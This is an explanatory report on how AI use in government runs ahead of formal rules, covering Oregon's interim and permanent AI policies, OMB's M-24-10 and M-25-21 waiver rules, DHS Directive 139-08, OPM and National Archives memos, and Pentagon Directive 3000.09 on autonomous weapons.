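# How AI practice runs ahead of formal rules, and what later rules take from it

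## Why AI is used before there are rules for it

Governments and companies often start using artificial intelligence (AI) before any law deals with it. In the meantime, they manage its use with staff memos, interim guidance, public promises, and waivers, in which an authorised official lets someone depart from a requirement. A *formal rule* is a statute, regulation or other binding requirement that is adopted through a set public procedure and that someone outside the body it binds can enforce. Anything that governs AI use until such a rule exists is a *stop-gap*. Some stop-gaps lapse, some stay for years, and some supply much of the content of the rule that replaces them.

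Oregon state agencies had interim guidance on AI for about two years before a permanent policy replaced it. The state's technology office, Enterprise Information Services, issued the guidance in June 2024. Terrence Woods, the state's chief information officer, updated it in September 2025 and February 2026, and that spring his office sent agencies a draft of the permanent policy. The final version, Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 16 June 2026.

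Much of Oregon's interim AI guidance carried over into its permanent policy. Under Woods's *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (2025), staff could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar tools only with the two least sensitive classes of state data. They could not use any output without human review or let it settle a final decision. The current advice to staff on the State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence* page keeps the same data limits and human review, with Copilot as the default tool. The permanent policy's main additions are a statewide registry of AI applications, an annual public report and a risk framework that agencies must follow. Its wording is also stricter in places. The rule that AI "should not" replace subject matter expertise in the draft, Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, became "must not"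 in the final text.

The June policy still falls a little short of a formal rule by the strict definition. It binds the agencies, and an office outside each agency polices it. But the draft went to the agencies for comment instead of through the public procedure that a regulation needs, and Woods can rewrite the text without going to the legislature.

### From company policy to statute

The table lists instruments from the weakest legal force to the strongest, and Oregon's policy falls somewhere in the middle.

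| Instrument | Who issues it | Who can change it | Who can check compliance | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's management | The same management, at any time | The company itself | Discipline for staff; usually nothing from outside |
| Voluntary commitment (a public promise that no law obliges a company to make) | A company, often at a government's request | The company | Journalists, researchers and customers, as far as the company discloses | Damage to reputation; possibly a consumer-protection claim if the promise misled buyers |
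| Interim guidance | An agency or a central technology office | The issuer, without consultation | Often the same organisations that have to follow it | Loss of access to the tool; discipline |
| Internal memo (an instruction to an organisation's own staff or units) | The head of the organisation, or a central office above it | The issuer or a successor, with a new memo | The issuing office and internal auditors | Discipline or pressure on budgets; outsiders can rarely sue |
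| Executive order | A president or governor | The same office-holder or a successor, with a signature | The issuer's own staff; courts, on whether the order exceeds the issuer's powers | Officials answer to the issuer; private companies face penalties only where a statute provides them |
| Regulation | An agency, using powers the legislature gave it | The agency, by repeating the procedure; the legislature can override it | The agency's inspectors and the courts | Fines, orders, lawsuits |
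| Statute | The legislature | The legislature | Regulators, courts and sometimes private plaintiffs | The penalties and remedies in the statute |

Only the last two rows are clearly formal rules. In the upper rows, compliance rests largely on reputation, public scrutiny and a company's internal governance. The lawyer Marco Pasqua makes this point about non-binding instruments generally in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*. Interim guidance and internal memos can also overlap (Oregon's guidance took the form of a memo). The main difference is that issuers of interim guidance say from the start that the guidance is temporary.

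A document's legal force is only a rough guide to its effect in practice. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes the Cybersecurity Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 an executive order and a White House budget office memo gave federal agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it. Agencies that did badly risked trouble with their technology budgets, which was enough to make the framework standard practice inside government and, through contracts, among many suppliers.

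Executive orders rank just below regulations in the table's order of legal force, but the main provision of Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is voluntary. Companies may submit unreleased frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. A later president could cancel the order by signing a new one.

### Why formal rules come late

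A US federal agency issuing a regulation must normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, names its legal authority, and lets the public comment. It then publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later for a "major" rule, roughly one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. For rules of about that size, the agency must also give a White House review office an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. Congress can vote to reject the final rule.

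Agencies need not seek comment on military functions, their own management and personnel, contracts or general statements of policy, and a good deal of government AI use falls into these categories. A memo is therefore enough for a department to tell its own employees how to use a chatbot. The Act also lets an agency that finds "good cause" issue a binding rule first and take comments afterwards. GAO found that agencies published 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 and issued 128 of them without a prior proposal, 55 of those in response to COVID-19.

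Estimates of how long the full procedure takes differ widely. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules took an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, though GAO warned that the sample was not representative. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first listing in the government's regulatory agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The libertarian Cato Institute published a much lower figure, a median of 401 days for 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014, with 46 per cent finished in under a year.

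These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a few rules that take a decade raise an average but barely change a median, and the Cato count includes 22 rules that skipped the proposal stage (without them the median is 440 days). For a contested rule in a new field, the longer estimates are probably the better guide. In the Cato data, the workplace safety regulator, whose rules industry almost always resists, issued only four rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. But the Cato analysis also shows that political will matters. After Congress passed its financial reform and health care laws in 2010, agencies completed 61 major rules under them by the end of 2012.

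In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text. They do most of the bargaining in "trilogues", meetings between the three institutions. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), on the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP), counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term and reports that 86 per cent of proposals passed at first reading. According to the service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024), those took 17 months on average, and laws that needed a second reading took 39. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to adoption in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time, and legislators had to add provisions on general-purpose models.

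AI developers release new models much faster than governments make rules. In a table of release dates kept by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI goes from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in six steps, on average 56 days apart. Anthropic's steps from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 average about 71 days. At OpenAI's pace, seven new versions would come out in Cato's median time for an agency to write a rule, nine in the average time for an EU law agreed at first reading, and 26 in GAO's four years.

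Test results support the same conclusion as the interval between versions, which could mislead on its own because version numbers are partly marketing. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's composite index of capability, and the strongest GPT-5.6 model scored 161 eleven months later. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* uses the same index and counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

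How much this matters depends on the rule's wording. A requirement that a human review every official decision applies to any model, but a rule that names a product, a capability or a size threshold soon goes out of date. Oregon's drafters seem to have run into this problem. Their spring draft defined a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that underlies chatbots, as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The June text has no such figure, so it will not need amending when smaller models become as capable.

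Sometimes rules are also delayed because the legislature fails to agree. Senator Ed Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in December 2025, but it had not reached a floor vote by September 2026, when Liu wrote. Liu also recalls the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012 that the president said he wanted to put into law. Industry attacked the 2015 draft bill as excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the contrast with the cybersecurity case to the government's leverage there through budgets and contracts. It had no comparable leverage over how private companies handled consumer data.

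### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if legislators could act faster, they would still face a problem that the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what it will do, because many effects appear only after wide use. By the time they know, firms have built on it, workers have trained on it and other systems depend on it, so it is hard to change. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse and watching for signs that a decision was wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem.

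Oregon shows this on a small scale. In June 2024 the state could have sent a memo steering its agencies to almost any AI tool, but it had little evidence about which would serve them well. Two years later every state employee has Copilot through the state's Microsoft software, and the state has built training and usage policies around it. The state presumably knows more now about what Copilot does well and badly, but would find it harder to switch.

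AI fits the dilemma imperfectly. A company that hosts a model can alter or withdraw it for all its users at once, which makes some late corrections easier than they would be for a road network. But regulators learn less by waiting than they would with a technology that changes more slowly, because what they learn about one model in spring may not hold for its successor that summer.

People who accept the dilemma still disagree about what to do. Some think limits should come first because early practice entrenches unsafe habits. An organisation usually sets up its first arrangement when oversight is thinnest. Oregon's interim memo, for instance, left each agency to monitor its own compliance. Others then copy the arrangement or build on it, and it can reach lock-in, where it persists because leaving it has become costly. Pasqua, who is broadly sympathetic to non-binding rules, concedes that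 firms and states may ignore them under strong commercial or political pressure. Liu fears "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability" if governments treat such measures as permanent. The argument for setting limits first is weakest where nobody yet knows enough to write a sensible one, since a bad rule can also become costly to abandon.

Others conclude that regulators learn from early practice. Guidance is easy to issue and revise, and the regulators who write it find out which requirements people can follow before a legislature makes them binding. Pasqua calls non-binding instruments a "living laboratory" for ideas such as risk assessments and audits, and traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. Liu adds that the early stage builds technical skill among regulators and gets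 companies used to cooperating. The evidence for this view is weak, because an idea's passage from guidelines into law shows that the guidelines had influence, but not that anyone tested the idea in between. Showing that would require a record of what happened while the interim guidance was in force.

### Rule-breaking and unauthorised use

AI use that runs ahead of formal rules is easy to confuse with use that breaks a rule already in force. Plenty of existing law applies to AI without mentioning it. Woods's 2025 memo told staff not to rely on AI to translate speech at public meetings, because federal and Oregon law already require equal access to government information regardless of language. An agency that replaced its interpreters with Copilot could not have argued that no rule applied yet. Use under a waiver is different, because an official with the power to do so has lifted the requirement,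 and anyone who stays within the waiver's terms breaks no rule.

AI use authorised by a memo, waiver or promise differs from use that no one authorised, such as when an employee pastes a draft letter into a personal chatbot account. Oregon now prohibits state employees from using unapproved AI systems for work, and its technology office monitors for such use and advises the chief information officer on how to limit it. Unauthorised use can spread a habit as effectively as an official pilot, but no official is accountable for it and there is no text to amend.

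## Waivers and internal memos in US civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that directs how federal agencies spend money and manage themselves, a role roughly like that of Woods's office in Oregon. Since 2024 it has set limits on agencies' use of AI by memo. The current memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. M-25-21 binds the agencies, but it creates no rights for the public, and OMB can replace it with another memo.

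The strictest part of M-25-21 concerns *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency using such a system must test it beforehand, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, let affected people appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. OMB calls these the minimum practices. If an agency does not follow them, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. (The memo leaves out national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own exemption memo, from March 2026.)

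### The parts of a waiver

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags possibly fraudulent claims. OMB presumes that this kind of fraud detection is high-impact, so every minimum practice applies. The agency wants to start using the software before the independent review, in which an employee who did not help develop the system checks the impact assessment.

A waiver has to name the practices it suspends and the system it covers, and the chief AI officer can grant it only after assessing the risks of that system in its setting. A waiver for the fraud software would not cover a chatbot that the agency bought a month later. Without this limit, a single waiver could suspend the practices across the whole agency without anyone looking at what each system does.

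The chief AI officer must consult other relevant officials about a waiver and cannot delegate the decision. If any manager could sign, the decision would often fall to someone with a deadline to meet. The restriction only partly solves that problem, because OMB also makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI adoption. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver.

The officer must then find that following the requirement would either "increase risks to safety or rights overall" or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first condition could apply to a safety mechanism that must act instantly to prevent harm, which OMB gives as an example of a system where waiting for human approval would be impracticable. The fraud software would have to qualify under the second, and OMB defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical". Even a loose test has some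 value, because the officer must make a specific claim that a later reader can dispute. Without a test, an auditor could confirm that the officer signed but would have no standard for judging whether signing was a mistake.

The officer must base the finding on the risk assessment and put it in writing. If the reasons for a waiver are not written down, a successor cannot tell whether they still apply and will probably leave the waiver in place.

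Within 30 days, the officer must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence. The agency must also publish a summary, for which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a deadline of 3 April 2026. If an agency keeps a use off its public list, it must still publish how many such uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. Without notice, people whose claims the software flagged could not find out that the review never happened, and Congress could not learn from the case.

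M-25-21 sets no end date for waivers. The officer must certify every year that each one is still valid, must reassess it if the system or its setting changes significantly, and may revoke it at any time. But the memo has no provision ending a waiver that the officer fails to certify. Such a waiver probably continues, whereas one with an end date would expire if nobody acted, and the software becomes harder to abandon the longer it is used.

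### Where the minimum practices came from

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the minimum practices through a decade of earlier work. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, and Andrew Selbst is a law professor. In 2014 a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for the use of "big data", and researchers held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Journalists and academics then documented particular harms. In 2016, for example, ProPublica found racial bias in the errors of a tool that courts used to assess defendants before trial. Companies and governments responded with statements of principle. One was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It sets out nine principles for the government's own use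 of AI and is still in force.

Principles like these don't specify what an agency should do in a particular case. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House white paper of October 2022, attached detailed practices to each of its five principles. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to turn practices from the Blueprint, and from a risk framework by the standards agency NIST, into binding requirements for agencies. Two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, had already required OMB to issue guidance on government AI.

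Friedler and Selbst compare the Blueprint's passage on testing with the one in M-24-10 and find several phrases in common. Both call for testing that follows "domain-specific best practices" under conditions that mirror real use as closely as possible. The nonbinding Blueprint thus supplied much of the wording of M-24-10, which bound every agency.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. The replacement, issued in April, kept most of the structure, including the exact wording of the waiver test. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI uses, and either follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI.

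The main changes affect individuals more than agencies. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights, and M-25-21 merges them. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let them opt out. M-25-21 also drops the words "equity" and "bias" and removes election systems and many uses in education from the list of purposes presumed to be high-impact. Friedler and Selbst say they cannot always tell a change of policy from an edit for length, since the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700.

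OMB also changed how agencies can be excused from the practices. Under M-24-10, an agency that could not meet them by December 2024 could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. It had to explain why, describe its interim safeguards and submit a plan for complying, and OMB would not renew the extension. Unlike a waiver, an extension was decided outside the agency and had a fixed end. M-25-21 has no extensions, but it gave every agency a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, and exempted pilots of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer certifies.

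Agencies can also now more easily decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Since 2025 "an appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The officer gives OMB the decision on request, although the 2025 memo's closing table of deadlines also lists an annual report. The agency must still publish a summary.

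Friedler and Selbst explain the continuity between the memos mainly by their function. Any government that wants its agencies to follow general principles needs what they call an "intermediate instrument", specific enough for OMB to check and general enough to cover both detecting invasive bullfrogs and predicting suicide risk. They also note that some of the same officials served in more than one administration, and that starting again would have meant another round of public comment. Friedler has some stake in finding that the 2024 memo lasted, but anyone can check the wording, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also stresses how much survived.

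### How many waivers agencies report

Agencies used the 2024 extensions unevenly. According to Friedler and Selbst, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 AI uses, 145 of which affected safety or rights, and had extensions for almost all of those 145. The Department of Justice reported 240 uses, 140 of which affected safety or rights, and took no extensions.

A low count of extensions can mean that an agency complied or that it never looked hard, because an agency that asks for an extension admits that its work is unfinished. Justice looks like the better complier on those figures, but it entered "None" under key risks for every system it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known for false alerts. The VA had written thorough risk evaluations for the systems it was already running without extensions, including a model that predicts veterans' suicide risk.

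The same caution applies to 2026. Shortly after the April deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covered the responses of 28 agencies the outlet had contacted. Most did not mention waivers in their inventories. The article gives no government-wide total and identifies only one waiver, at the Department of Energy. The chief AI officer waived independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work, and told OMB. Yet the department classes the tool as not high-impact, and such tools need no waiver.

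One confirmed waiver is very few for a government this size. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 12 per cent of reported uses were high-impact, which comes to about 430.

This is partly because some agencies did the compliance work. The VA filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, though Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory had less detail on safeguards than its 2024 one. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the requirements.

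Agencies also had easier ways to avoid the compliance requirements than seeking a waiver. The VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but, on examination, not high-impact, or about one for every four they did put in the category. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not updated their inventories at the time of FedScoop's report. A waiver requires a written finding, a report to OMB and a published summary, so an agency that can relabel a system has little reason to ask for one.

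### Homeland Security Directive 139-08

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses AI to identify people by their faces, search their phones and sort tips about them. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts 51 high-impact uses in the department's January inventory and another 46 that DHS had presumed high-impact and then decided were not. One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers find people. DHS reasoned that ELITE outputs only standardised addresses, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision.

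DHS next updated its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. A partial government shutdown had limited its work in the spring. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some improvements. DHS had filled in most of the safeguards for its high-impact uses and moved an airport screening tool into that category. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the entries it had completed for the app.

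The department then rewrote its own AI rules. Directive 139-08, first issued in 2025, governs AI use across DHS. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* describes the original list of banned uses. Revision 01 took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that it keeps a ban on improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". A new clause lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

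Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer can lift a ban without telling Congress or the public, that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office has to review the decision, and that the waiver never expires. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that the consistency condition would restrain anyone, because a competent official could always write a justification that explained away the conflict.

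Wilkinson does not quote DHS defending the clause. The only official response concerns a $125 million contract that ICE gave Thomson Reuters Special Services in September, for services that would allow monitoring of a million people and early detection of possible crime or fraud. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

The consistency condition does limit the clause in one way. Government-wide policy already governs waivers of OMB's minimum practices, so OMB's test, the 30-day report and the public summary should still apply to those waivers. However, M-25-21 does not list banned uses. DHS added the bans itself, so OMB's waiver conditions do not apply to the bans, and only the department's own conditions limit the officer. If the officer lifted a ban, the newly permitted system might still count as high-impact, and DHS would then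 have to test and monitor it.

There is a reasonable argument for allowing exceptions even to a ban, because drafters cannot foresee every case and officials who face an absolute rule may interpret it until it no longer covers what they want to do. A waiver at least identifies who is responsible for the exception. The argument is much weaker if no outsider ever sees the decision. An agency can also limit its waiver power without giving it up. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers of OMB's practices only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a clear written determination.

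### Deciding that a use is not high-impact

ICE might not need a waiver if its lawyers concluded that the monitoring was not "improper". Agencies can avoid many rules by deciding that the rules do not cover what they are doing. The dispute over OMB's practices is mostly about the phrase "principal basis".

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent departments a memo on AI in hiring. OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes decisions on federal employment and pre-employment screening. Even so, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM concluded four uses are generally not high-impact: writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer, and analysing hiring statistics.

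A listed use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. OPM reasons that the output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. The minimum practices therefore do not apply. To account for OMB's statement that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, OPM holds that a human's presence alone does not exempt a use, but a review thorough enough to justify the decision by itself does.

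OPM wanted to reassure agencies that had been "overly cautious", as its chief information officer, Adam Starr, put it. He is probably right about drafting job announcements, where an impact assessment would add little. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how they treat applicant evaluation. He pointed out that AI can summarise a candidate and make a recommendation that heavily influences the outcome without any of the safeguards applying.

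Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the AI recommends 20, and an official reads those 20 files carefully. OPM's reasoning holds for those 20. But nobody has reviewed the other 380, so the AI's output was the main reason for rejecting them. By OPM's own standard, that use should count as high-impact unless the agency also reviews the rejected files.

Staff may not have time to review AI output. An IT official at the Agriculture Department says staff cuts have made it untenable to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If reviewers elsewhere are as stretched, many will approve what the AI suggests without properly checking it, and OPM's exclusion will cover systems that do not meet its condition.

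Agencies have also applied the same definition of high-impact AI differently. In January, DHS listed as high-impact an ICE tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. DHS had retired the tool by July, a month before OPM advised that applicant evaluation usually falls outside the category.

The problem predates the current administration, because "principal basis" was already in the Biden memo, M-24-10. An analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security criticised DHS for interpreting that memo's standard narrowly too. The Blueprint had used a broader test, covering systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. Friedler told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether an output is a principal basis, since AI usually works by informing a person. She suggested the much easier question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test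 would also cover many minor uses, so agencies would have to follow the practices for more systems or grant many more waivers.

### AI prompts and federal records

An inspector or a rejected applicant can usually establish whether an official really reviewed the evidence only if the agency has kept what the AI produced. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, addressed this in a memo to agencies. Graham (2026) reported on the memo in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, the day after OPM issued its own memo.

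Under the Federal Records Act, information is a record if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and preserved it, or has reason to, as evidence of the agency's activities or for its informational value. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* concludes that using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what staff do next, including whether they rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system.

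A meeting summary sent to colleagues is likely to be a record, but a log of prompts that an employee keeps only as a memory aid likely is not. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes the exclusion of such logs as an exception for "personal convenience". Treating them like rough notes on paper is sensible, because agencies have never had to keep every employee's rough notes.

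The comparison is less convincing when the AI contributes to a decision. A hiring official might ask a chatbot to compare three finalists, read the answer, close the window and choose one. Relying on the answer in a decision counts towards treating it as a record. But under the Archives' guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that ChatGPT or Claude merely retains, unless someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. Whether the answer survives may therefore depend on whether the official chose to save it. Even if it is a record, the agency may be able to destroy it soon, because the Archives lets agencies discard "transitory" records they no longer need.

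Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Just Security, 2026) that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The statute gives this objection some support because it requires agencies to *make* adequate documentation of their decisions as well as preserve it. An agency therefore cannot fully answer the objection by showing that nobody saved anything. The Archives reminds agencies that their policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and document substantive decisions, but it lets each agency decide when that requires keeping a prompt.

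The Archives is interpreting a statute that still applies in full, so there is no waiver here, and no officer's signature, finding specific to a system or report to OMB.

### How the instruments compare

The table covers OMB's arrangements and the three agency documents. The entries on notice, review and end date for Directive 139-08 follow Bowman's account.

| Instrument | Test | Notice | Outside review | End date |
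|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension under M-24-10 (2024) | The agency cannot feasibly comply in time, and has a plan to do so | Request to OMB | OMB decides | One year at most, no renewal |
| Waiver under M-25-21 | Complying would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | OMB within 30 days; public summary | None before the waiver takes effect | None; yearly certification |
| Pilot exemption under M-25-21 | Limited scale and duration; chief AI officer certifies | Central list in the agency; notice to participants where possible | None | "Limited" duration, with no set length |
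| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact (M-25-21) | The output is not a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | Chief AI officer; public summary; OMB on request | None required | None; chief AI officer may reopen it |
| Waiver under DHS Directive 139-08 | Consistency with law, regulation and government-wide policy | None to Congress or the public | None by the privacy or civil rights offices | None |
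| OPM hiring memo | An official independently reviews the data and reasoning and adopts the result | As for any finding that a use is not high-impact | None required | Stands until OPM or OMB changes the interpretation |
| National Archives memo | Whether staff relied on the material, circulated it or put it into an agency system | None for material that is not a record | Archives approves disposal schedules, for records only | Stands until the Archives or a court changes the interpretation |

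## Military AI: limits set by directive, contract and use

OMB's minimum practices do not cover national security systems, so most limits on military AI in the United States come from an internal Pentagon directive, the terms on which companies sell AI to the armed forces, and what soldiers have grown used to doing with automated weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fought in public and in two courts over who may write the terms of sale.

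### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, annotated the current one, which took effect in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites the requirement to reissue directives periodically as one reason for the update.

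The directive binds the armed services and the department's civilian staff, and the department can rewrite it without any public procedure. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen stresses that it is policy, not statute, and that the process for revising it is too slow for the technology. The directive therefore changes about as slowly as a regulation, but nobody outside the department can enforce it.

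A new autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior Pentagon officials in addition to the ordinary weapons review, according to the Congressional Research Service. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve it before formal development. Before the armed forces can field it, the first two must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

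The review had apparently never taken place by 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had waived the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a more favourable explanation. Under the 2012 version, senior officials had to certify that a weapon met 11 extra requirements, each backed by considerable evidence, and no part of the department had even tried.

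The directive's exemptions probably explain part of the empty record. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen, are generally exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden missile attack, provided they do not select people as targets. The three officials therefore usually do not review the automated weapons that armed forces use most.

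The 2023 definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them and described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department has moved faster on the organisation that will use such weapons. In June, President Trump directed the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

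### Treaty talks and the Bode–Huelss argument

No binding treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations in New York, but its resolutions do not bind states.

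Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, argue that standards for the use of force grow out of what militaries repeatedly do as well as what governments negotiate. They make this argument in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) and at greater length in their book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022). Their main case is air defence. For decades, ships and missile batteries have carried systems that detect and track incoming objects, rank them by threat and, in some modes, fire. The operator's part has shrunk to watching a screen and perhaps stopping an attack within seconds. Armed forces adopted this arrangement because missiles are fast, without public debate about whether it left a person enough control. When states began to ask how much human control a weapon needs, little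 control was already normal.

Bode's evidence that this control is weak comes largely from accidents, which she examined with Tom Watts in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and the crew had very little time to question it. Days later a Patriot destroyed a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how the system reaches its targeting decisions, know what is happening around them, and be able to challenge the machine. Automation makes all three harder, because the software is complex and operators spend most of their time monitoring, then must decide with almost no warning.

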